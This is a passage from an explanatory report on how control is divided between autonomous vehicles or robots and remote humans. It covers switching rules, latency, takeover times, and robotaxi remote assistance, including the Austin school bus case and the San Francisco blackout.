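response rate × gain from a human decision > marginal cost of delay

Suppose a drone has asked its operator which way to go round an obstacle. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 per second, and a human decision is worth 4 units more than the drone's own, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units per second. Because the obstacle is getting closer, the loss from delay after *t* seconds is 0.05*t* units per second, which reaches 0.4 after eight seconds. The drone should therefore wait up to eight seconds for a reply, then act on its own decision.

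If the link loses half the replies, they arrive at 0.05 per second, so the left side falls to 0.2 and the drone should wait four seconds. With no link, the left side is zero and the drone should act at once.

| Link | Replies per second | Best waiting time | Chance of a reply by then | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 8 s | 55% | 1.25 |
| Half the replies lost | 0.05 | 4 s | 18% | 0.37 |
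| None | 0 | 0 s | 0% | 0 |

The figures also show why Scerri and colleagues objected to a single transfer of control. On the good link, a drone that asks and waits indefinitely does 1 unit worse on average than one that never asks, because an occasional very late reply does so much harm. A drone that asks and then acts after eight seconds does better than either.

Link quality matters here because the machine chooses how long to wait, and a worse link shortens the time worth waiting. It did not affect the earlier comparison of consent and veto, because both protocols had the same fixed chance of completing an exchange.

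The four-second figure assumes that the operator keeps sending replies and the link loses half of them on average. If the operator replies only once, each second of silence makes it more likely that the link has already lost the reply, and the drone should stop waiting after about 3.3 seconds. The drone also needs to detect the link's state. If it misses a dead link, it will wait the full eight seconds for a reply that cannot arrive, with a penalty of 1.6 units.

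A D move can help here. If the drone can reset the marginal penalty for delay to zero by slowing down or circling, it is worth doing so after eight seconds and waiting again, provided that the manoeuvre itself carries a penalty of less than about 1.25 units. Repeating such a move does its own harm, as happened with the meeting that was moved almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues therefore plan the whole sequence in advance, since one longer delay may do less harm than many small ones.

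They planned with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, so a computer can look ahead and find the best sequence of actions. In their experiments, the agent made more decisions itself when the cost of transferring control was higher, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also acted more independently when the cost of D moves (rearranging things) was very low or very high than when it was in between.

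The improved Electric Elves ran for over six months and made many thousands of these decisions. Scerri and colleagues report that its choices were consistently sensible, and that it often transferred control several times when a user did not answer. This is their own assessment of an office system, where an error usually means a missed meeting. Users still wanted to be able to overrule the system, so the group added constraints that let them forbid an action or insist on being asked. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend the same kind of strategy for current AI agents, which also have to decide when to act, ask or wait.

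The gain from a human decision is the least reliable number in the calculation. The machine has to estimate how good its own choice would be, and if it is confident in a wrong choice, it will calculate no benefit from asking. It can also overestimate the human. In the Austin school bus case, the software asked a person for help and got the wrong answer, so the gain was negative.

### Waiting for a delayed pilot

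A drone about to meet another aircraft can partly calculate from geometry whether it or its pilot can act better. Tabassum, Bai and Kleski (2020), in *Detect-and-Avoid with delayed pilot commands*, designed an allocation agent for a drone with onboard collision-avoidance software and a remote pilot whose commands arrive late.

The agent's inputs are the other aircraft's relative position in three dimensions, its horizontal speed, its heading and the relative vertical speed. Before any flight, a Markov decision process with two actions, wait and manoeuvre, rewards waiting but heavily penalises letting the aircraft come too close. From 1.5 million simulated trajectories, the group produced a map of how long the drone can wait in each situation. In flight, if the time on the map is longer than the expected delay, the drone waits for the pilot. Otherwise the software overrides the pilot and avoids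 the other aircraft itself. When a late command arrives, the software blends it into a manoeuvre that stays closer to what the pilot intended.

The group compared this design with the same drone without the waiting rule in 1,000 simulated encounters with a constant delay. The aircraft never came closer than the required separation, and the drone received 21.12% more of the pilot's commands. Its average deviation from the planned path was almost the same. A later set of 10,000 simulated encounters also produced no near mid-air collisions. In this design, software that could take over gave the pilot more influence because it could detect when there was time to wait for the pilot's commands.

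One weakness of the map is that it defines waiting time as an average over all the paths that lead to a collision, weighted by their probability. If half of those paths take 10 seconds and half take 30, the average is 20, so a drone that expects a 15-second delay will wait for the pilot even though the faster paths leave too little time. The simulations didn't produce such a failure, but a cautious designer would probably use one of the shorter times instead of the average.

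### Judging the state of the human

The allocation agent requires information about the other aircraft and the delay, but not about the pilot's alertness. Some designs are meant to assess the operator as well. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) presents HierEMICS, which switches control of a mobile robot between a remote operator and the software. Its inputs include the operator's state and intent, and it ranks the reasons for switching by how critical they are.

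The study compared HierEMICS with an earlier switcher, EMICS, in a detailed simulation of disaster response and remote inspection. HierEMICS produced fewer collisions, more efficient switching and fewer conflicts in which human and software competed for control. Since EMICS could also switch control by itself, the improvement suggests that a better switching rule can reduce conflict in mixed-initiative systems and improve their performance. The robot and its surroundings were simulated, so the study does not show how well HierEMICS would work with real sensors and a real radio link.

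Judging how well a human can act is difficult even at close range. Inagaki notes that physiological sensors can react to small passing changes, that performance measures show a drop only after it has happened, and that a rule tuned for an average operator may suit neither a relaxed nor an overloaded one. An operator who looks away from the video may be distracted or checking a map. With a remote operator, the readings also stop arriving when the link fails.

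The robot's condition matters as much as the operator's. In *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) consider cases where trouble affects the operator and the robot unequally. Their software predicts the robot's "health", a running measure of how far its performance has degraded, and adjusts the operator's share of control to keep the robot's health high. One version switches between fixed modes, and another blends the two sets of commands in a varying ratio. They have tested both versions only in simulated feasibility studies.

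*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), both from the University of Illinois, model the human and the software as players in a game with a shared objective. The inputs are the state of the vehicle, the expected future cost under each controller, the cost to each player of switching, and a single number for the operator's behaviour, the probability *p* that the human will succeed in overriding the software.

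Let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving the software in control instead of the human. Let *h* and *a* be the switching costs for the human and the software. With *h* = 1, *a* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, the rule works like this:

- If the software has control, it keeps it while *D* is below *h*/*p*, which is 2.
- When *D* is between 2 and *a*/(1 − *p*), which is 6, the human should override the software without waiting for its agreement.
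- When *D* is above 6, both should agree to pass control to the human.
- If the human has control, both should agree to pass it to the software only when the software is better by at least *h* + *a*, which is 4.

The penalties for switching thus mean that whoever has control keeps it unless the other party is better by a large enough margin. Control passes to the human when the human is better by 2 and returns to the software only when the software is better by 4, so small fluctuations don't make it switch back and forth. Avoiding rapid switching matters because, in one experiment Inagaki reviews, very short cycles between manual and automatic control disrupted people's performance.

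Banik and Hovakimyan introduce *p* as a summary of human behaviour, but it can also represent an unreliable link. If the link loses half the override commands, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and *h*/*p* rises from 2 to 4. Trying to intervene is then worthwhile only when the software is doing considerably worse.

Both papers give the human the higher authority. The software can take control only by agreement, even from a human who does nothing. This avoids the surprise that Mercier and colleagues recorded, but it also rules out the ground collision system, so a pilot who had fainted would keep control.

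The 2025 paper applies the rule to a vehicle following a path with straight and curved segments, and the takeover strategy differs between the two. The 2026 paper applies it to holding a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, at a set altitude, where it achieved a lower value of the cost function than leaving either party in control throughout. Because the rule can also choose to keep the same controller throughout, some advantage is almost guaranteed if the model is right. These were numerical examples, with a mathematical feedback rule in place of the human. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated *p* against real operators. They propose estimating it during operation from how often the operator intervenes, but on an unreliable link a low count could mean either that the operator trusts the system or that commands were lost.

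### Learning when to switch from experts

It is hard to specify how likely and how bad each outcome is for a robot that picks things up, so in *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) train a switcher on examples of what experts did. The switcher selects whether a robot arm follows a remote human or runs its own policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It runs on the robot, so it still works when the link fails.

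A small network estimates how likely it is that an expert would soon hand over control. It uses the recent history of the link's latency, the variation in that latency, the share of lost messages, the positions of the arm's joints, who has control, and four visual cues. These cues estimate whether the task is progressing, whether the scene has stopped changing, whether the gripper is engaged with its target, and whether something has gone wrong.

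A gate then passes control to the other party when that score is 0.40 or higher. The gate can't fire again until the score has fallen below 0.30 and a cooldown of 20 updates has passed. The cooldown lasts a third of a second in the simulation and two-thirds of a second on the real arm. The gap between the thresholds stops one sustained high score from switching control back and forth.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm that put oranges on a plate and a real one that did the same with yellow ducks. Software imposed the network trouble and changed its severity every eight seconds. The round-trip delay ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds, and at the highest severity every command was lost. Each method had ten attempts in each setting. The switcher's success rate was close to that of continuous human control and 30 to 40 percentage points higher than that of the robot's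 own policy, with the human in control for only 19.8% to 27.4% of the control steps.

This is the most direct evidence here that shifting control can work with a physical robot, a human operator and a failing link, but it is limited. Each method had only ten attempts, so a gain of 30 to 40 percentage points is three or four extra successes. The trials on the real arm were also supervised, and the logs show four manual switches alongside 18 by the learned switcher, so someone was still correcting its choices.

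The gate also does not separately check whether the party about to receive control can use it. It switches control whenever the score is high enough, and relies on its training to avoid handing the arm to a human on a dead link. If it made that mistake, the real arm would treat the last command as stale after half a second and hold its position. This is harmless when the arm is beside a plate of plastic ducks, but a car moving at 50 km/h with the same timeout would travel about seven metres before its software treated the command as stale.

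## The view that the vehicle should drive and the human only advise

If a car accepts no steering commands over the network, it can't act on a stale one. That is the main attraction of leaving the software in control for the whole journey and using a remote operator only for information. Nearly all the large American companies that run driverless cars or trucks claim to work this way, although some also give their staff stronger powers.

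### Why keep the driving on board

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, requires a truck to stay safe even if it asks for help and nobody answers, such as by pulling off the freeway on its own. Interiano (2026) set out this requirement in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, one of seven letters that companies sent to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator investigating remote assistance.

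Remote advice usually comes too late for emergencies. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Markey that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a car requests it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so advice that slow can't prevent a collision. The software does the braking and swerving, and McNamara said that Waymo doesn't intend remote advice for that purpose.

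A faster network would make little difference. Even between a car and Waymo's centres abroad, the median one-way latency is about 250 milliseconds, so a round trip takes only about half a second. The agent needs the rest of the time to look at the scene and respond.

The arrangement also needs far fewer people. A remote driver can steer only one car at a time, whereas an adviser is free to help another after a few seconds. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty, or one for every 43 cars.

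Each request goes to any free agent with the right certification, which makes waits shorter than if each agent had a fixed group of cars. Suppose each car sends a request about every 16 minutes and an answer takes 20 seconds on average, which would keep the agents busy 90% of the time. A request would wait about three minutes if each agent looked after 43 particular cars, but less than a second if all 70 agents could take any request. These figures assume that requests arrive at random, so they don't hold when many cars meet the same problem at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

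### One request at Waymo

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. With the details in McNamara's letter, the request would go roughly like this:

1. *Question.* The software can't tell which lane the cones close, so it asks remote assistance. It may also ask when it could confidently proceed, which McNamara calls a safety redundancy.
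2. *Matching.* The system finds a free agent with certification for that type of request. The simplest requests are checks on whether the car is empty or clean, and the harder ones involve finding a way round an obstacle.
3. *Inspection.* The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. *Waiting.* The software continues to drive and to work on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, according to McNamara, it resolves the question before the agent answers.
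5. *Answer.* The agent may indicate which lane the cones close, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.
6. *Decision.* The software checks the answer against current conditions, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
7. *Afterwards.* The agent returns to the pool. If the car has stopped and can't continue, Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it.

McNamara pointed Markey to a video in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because its software had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

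### When the vehicle refuses good advice

A vehicle needs the power to refuse because a path that was safe when the agent proposed it can be unsafe by the time the car could take it, as with the cyclist. Refusal also limits what an intruder with an agent's account could do, and both McNamara and Interiano mention it among their security measures.

Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, assured Markey that a car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent had an outdated picture. But the software can detect such a conflict only by interpreting its sensor data, and it may reject good advice if it misinterprets that data.

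Suppose a sheet of plastic lies across the only open lane. The agent recognises it and proposes driving over it, but the software classifies it as a solid object and rejects the proposal. Repeating the advice won't help, because the software will still classify the plastic as solid. The car blocks the lane until the plastic blows away or someone arrives to move the car.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents propose 1,000 paths, of which 20 are unsafe when they reach the car. The software correctly rejects 18 of those 20 but also rejects 5% of the 980 safe ones, so it makes 49 needless refusals to avoid 18 unsafe manoeuvres. That is worthwhile if an unsafe manoeuvre does at least about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Hitting a cyclist is far worse than a few minutes' delay, but the comparison is closer when the stopped car is blocking an ambulance and the unsafe path would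 only have scraped a kerb.

This calculation works for paths because the software can compare a path with the positions of the objects around it. An answer to a factual question is harder to check. The software asked because it couldn't determine the answer reliably, so it may have little independent evidence to catch a wrong reply.

### The school bus in Austin

The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin had sent a question of this kind to the agent in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No".

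According to the NTSB, the incident happened in daylight and clear weather on a dry, undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo stood still, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it after the human agent replied. Until that reply, the Waymo software had behaved better than the human drivers around it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses the case to challenge the companies' assurances that a vehicle would ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the agent's answer.

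The first two possibilities don't seem to explain much. The agent was in Michigan, and Markey's office objects to foreign licences only among Waymo's overseas staff. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

The car's decision to follow the answer matters more. McNamara doesn't explain how the software weighs an answer against its own evidence, but a simple probability calculation shows how a wrong "No" could prevail. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

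(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%.

If the software had started at 99%, the same answer would have lowered the probability to about 67%, and the car should have stayed where it was. The ability to reject advice therefore protects against a mistaken agent mainly when the software had already assigned a high probability to the right answer.

Even 4.5% is too high a risk near children, since about one pass in 22 would be illegal. The software could ask a second agent, whose "No" would reduce the chance of an illegal pass to about 0.1% if the two agents made mistakes independently. But two people watching the same video might well make the same mistake. A stricter rule would keep the car stationary until the software classified the signals as off. The agent could then prolong a stop but not end one, but more cars would get stuck behind parked buses.

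The software also made this kind of error without a wrong answer from an agent. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo finished updating the affected cars in November 2025, two months before the Austin agent's mistake. Asking a human therefore added a second check, but the human and the software could both fail at the same kind of scene.

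Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a Waymo had passed another stopped bus in Austin on 25 March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA's query of 9 November covered 2,895 vehicles and most of the incidents had occurred after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

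### Where advice becomes control

The plastic sheet example shows a practical problem with limiting the remote operator to advice. If the software rejects every suggestion, someone has to travel to the car to move it. Some companies have therefore built tools that let remote operators do more than advise.

Tesla gives its remote operators the most control. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, told Markey in a letter that operators don't drive the cars remotely in normal operation, but may temporarily take direct control as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, though elsewhere in the letter Steakley wrote that direct input can start only when the car is stationary. The system also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands.

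At 10 mph a car moves about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the delay matters again, though much less than at normal road speeds. Tesla gave Markey no latency figures.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. McNamara wrote that a specially trained agent in the US could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it was out of the traffic lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

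| Company | What the remote person can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Offer information or advice | The truck accepts no remote steering, braking or acceleration |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | The software can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another, or direct it to move or stop in unusual scenes | The software carries out a manoeuvre only if it judges it safe |
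| Waymo | Answer questions, propose paths and, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car forward | The software can refuse a path; the forward movement is slow and short |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and drive it as a last resort | Direct driving has a 10 mph cap |

May Mobility's approvals look a lot like the consent protocol. Its software needs a human's permission before it departs from behaviour the company has approved in advance. Under an ordinary consent rule, the machine must carry out whatever the operator approves, but May Mobility's software can still choose not to act, so either party can prevent the manoeuvre.

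Companies usually define the boundary by who performs the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and responding to traffic. By that definition, the Austin agent only assisted, while a Tesla operator moving a car at 10 mph is driving. The definition is useful for assigning skills and training, since a driver needs a fast connection and quick reactions, but the Austin case showed that it is less useful for judging influence.

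The industry also wrote much of this vocabulary. Interiano said that Aurora "led the charge" for clear definitions in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, whose best-practice document is now cited in many of the arguments. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme, including whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance. McNamara reported that the programme conformed to the consortium's document. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its agents aren't remote drivers as the industry defines the term, but it can't show whether that definition covers everything the public should worry about.

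### How much the vehicles depend on people

The dispute became political in February 2026. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Carter (2026), a Republican representative, then urged the Department of Transportation to investigate the use of assistants based abroad.

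McNamara confirmed that about half of Waymo's agents were in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and are trained on the road rules of the places they serve. Staff in the US handle the most complex emergencies. Markey's office found no other company with overseas agents, and argued that a foreign licence can't replace an American one because the rules differ. That concern is reasonable when agents answer questions about school buses, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan.

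Markey (2026) also asked each company how often its vehicles needed remote help and how often the help changed what they did. None gave a rate. Markey's office argued that this omission hides the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". If people often help the cars through difficult scenes, the companies' safety claims partly describe a combined system of humans and software.

The companies gave several reasons for keeping the rates private. McNamara called them trade secrets that would help competitors, and argued that the number of requests isn't very informative because cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. He added that requests per mile had fallen as the software improved. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility wrote that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional's Samuel Wempe said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions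 in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests the software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, objects to treating the Senate testimony as a confession of something shameful, and wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. This answers the charge that any remote help is a kind of fraud, but not the request for numbers, which would be just as useful if the partnership were working well.

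Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* pointed out that Waymo had kept even its staffing confidential until then. Those figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles and make about 400,000 trips in that time, so agents can give them at most 10.6 seconds of attention per mile, or about 1.8 minutes per trip.

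This rules out the idea that people are secretly driving the whole fleet. But if an answer takes 20 seconds, the ceiling allows about one answer every two miles. The same staffing could also mean one answer every 200 miles, if the agents spend most of their time waiting. The amount of attention is also a poor measure of its importance, since answering "No" about a school bus may take only a moment.

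McNamara is right that a raw count would mix checks for a dirty seat with proposals to drive round an obstacle. The companies could solve this by publishing rates for each type of request, along with the share of answers that changed the driving plan, the share that the software rejected and the share that later proved wrong. Waymo already records requests by city and time of day and assesses agents on correctness, so it probably has most of these numbers.

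Markey's office also criticised the differences in latency. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for messages from Motional's vehicles to its agents. The office cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research or federal standard establishes what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A stationary car waiting for advice can tolerate a longer delay than a moving car that needs steering.

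Several companies told Markey that their vehicles stop or pull over if they lose contact with an agent, which his office took as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human help. This shows that the service depends on people, because passengers can't reach their destination while the car is stopped, but not that the car needs human help to avoid a crash, as long as the software can find a safe place to stop.

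When Markey's office published the findings, it promised legislation on where agents work, what qualifications they need, how much latency is acceptable and what companies must report. The reporting rules would be most relevant to the dispute about autonomy if they required companies to count the agents' answers that changed what a vehicle did.

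## Can a remote human respond in time?

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a remotely controlled mechanical hand whose movements lagged behind theirs by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called move-and-wait. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one.

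This habit made their performance predictable. Each wait adds the delay plus a short reaction time, so roughly

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time).

If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and wait five times, it would take about 27 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds per wait. The operator can still do the job, but more slowly. Precise work slows down the most because it needs the most corrections.

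The same habit appeared decades later in research on remote surgery. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to move and pause, and the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to keep them from pausing.

Ferrell's operators could take their time because nothing happened while they waited, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. A remote driver can use move-and-wait only if the car can first slow down or stop.

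### Where the seconds go

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h meets something it can't handle and calls a remote operator who wasn't watching it. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 0.15 s | 2 m |
| The operator notices the alert | 1 s | 14 m |
| The operator works out what is happening | 3 s | 42 m |
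| The operator decides what to do | 1 s | 14 m |
| The command reaches the car | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Total | 5.25 s | 73 m |

The two network delays total 250 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 3.5 metres. It travels another 69 metres during the human's five seconds, and firm braking would then take about 14 metres more. Halving the network delay would save less than two metres, whereas halving the human's time would save about 35.

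The balance is different for an operator who is already steering. That person has the scene in mind but is constantly making small corrections, each in response to an old picture.

### Steering with an old picture

A simple model shows why delay can do little harm up to a point and then a great deal. Let *x* be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the driver steers back at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, which is *τ* seconds old:

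d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *k* measures how sharply the driver corrects. If *kτ* is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the centre. Above that, it overshoots and swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings grow until the car leaves the lane. A driver with *k* = 2 per second can steer smoothly with a delay of up to 0.18 seconds and loses control when the delay reaches about 0.79 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the driver can avoid overshooting only by correcting about 2.7 times less sharply, which is too slow for a sudden bend. Real cars and drivers are more complicated, and people can partly make up for a delay by anticipating.

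*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes a simulation in which a car had to keep to its lane at six levels of latency, with 30 runs at each. At the lowest level, the median delay was about 62 milliseconds for video and 8 to 10 milliseconds for commands. The next three levels added delay only to the video. The last two repeated two of those video delays and added delay to the commands as well, so the researchers could separate the effect of an old picture from that of a late command. As the title indicates, performance did not fall in proportion to the delay.

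However, a control program did the steering, and it behaved identically in every run, which made the comparison clean. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) warns that such a program doesn't capture human prediction, adaptation or reaction delay. The study therefore added trials in which people drove a one-tenth-scale car over a real wireless network. A model car is safe to crash, but it doesn't reproduce the dynamics of a full-sized one.

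The vehicle itself can also add delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared the steering input with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was low overall but reached 750 milliseconds, largely because of the vehicle's steering system. The researchers considered the teleoperated system safe only below 20 km/h. They based this limit on their reading of the lag and did not compare accidents at different speeds. A car travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds at 20 km/h, compared with about 10 metres at 50 km/h.

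Variation in the delay, called jitter, also makes remote driving harder. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work finding that remote operation tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A driver can learn to steer 200 milliseconds early to offset a constant delay, but no single adjustment works when the delay keeps changing. Engineers can remove the variation by holding each video frame until it is as old as the slowest one. If frames take between 100 and 300 milliseconds to arrive, the driver then sees all of them 300 milliseconds late.

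A company's worst-case latency matters more to a remote driver than its average. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that May Mobility's one-way latency was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 2 metres in 140 milliseconds and 7 metres in 500. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Motional's latency was 300 milliseconds for information from the vehicle but 80 for messages to it, so the delay its operators face is mainly in what they see.

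*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) argues that latency will remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future and that remote operators should give the vehicle commands to carry out instead of steering it. Another reason it gives is that the operator can't feel physical cues such as acceleration, the slope of the road and the resistance of the pedals, which a faster network wouldn't restore.

### How quickly drivers take over

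The five seconds allotted to the human in the table are harder to check. Most of the evidence comes from conditionally automated cars, where the driver may read or watch a video but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel slightly or pressing the brake.

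A 2019 analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues covered 520 takeover cases from earlier studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated a lower average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in real cars. Those drivers were presumably test drivers who were paying attention, so their average may be a poor guide to how quickly ordinary people would take over while watching a film.

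Circumstances changed the times considerably:

- In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in dense traffic.
- Li and colleagues interrupted people who were reading. The younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and the older ones 4.33.
- Yoon and colleagues found that people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert alone and 1.88 when the alert also vibrated.

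The average response time is a poor basis for a safety margin because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. If a car allowed 2.72 seconds, many drivers using their phones would not be ready to take over. But more time is not always better. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time allowed grows past the time required, then get worse when it is too long. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

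First input is also a weak measure of an adequate response, because a driver who turns the wheel after two seconds may still not know about the motorcycle in the next lane.

### How a remote operator differs

All participants in those experiments sat in a vehicle or a vehicle simulator. They could look up and see the road in every direction, and they usually remembered some of the last few minutes of the journey.

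According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla's remote operators watch a queue of help requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a case. They therefore start each case without having seen what led up to it.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) used expert interviews to break a remote takeover into steps. The vehicle sends a notification, and the operator checks and confirms it, connects, and assesses the situation. Once the vehicle has reached a safe state, the operator takes over driving. Once past the difficulty, the operator brings the vehicle back to a safe state and asks it to resume driving itself. The interviews didn't yield times for these steps, but a driver in the car, who only has to look up, doesn't need several of them. If confirming and connecting took two seconds, the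 car in the example would travel 28 metres before the operator had seen anything.

A remote operator may be quicker than a driver in some respects, because the operator is trained, at work and waiting for requests, whereas a driver may be half asleep. Five seconds still seems optimistic for someone who starts with no knowledge of the scene, though an operator who has been watching the car continuously could respond faster. The experts require a safe state first, which suggests that they don't want a moving car to depend on how quickly the operator responds.

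### The blackout of 20 December 2025

All these estimates assume that an operator is free. On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without electricity at one point.

Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon, and Waymo's cars handled the outage for several hours. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). When the software requested a human's confirmation before crossing, the car stayed stopped until an agent replied.

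Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm the requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It had already begun to bring some back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power too. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

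Waymo was slow to give numbers. At a conference on 9 January, a company representative told the commission only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that its fleet had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

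KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both reported that figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two.

The city's figures are worse. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. First responders moved a car in at least four incidents. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of their time on those calls on hold, including much of one 53-minute call.

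One ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came across a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine's route through Chinatown, and a third delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, so the true totals are probably higher.

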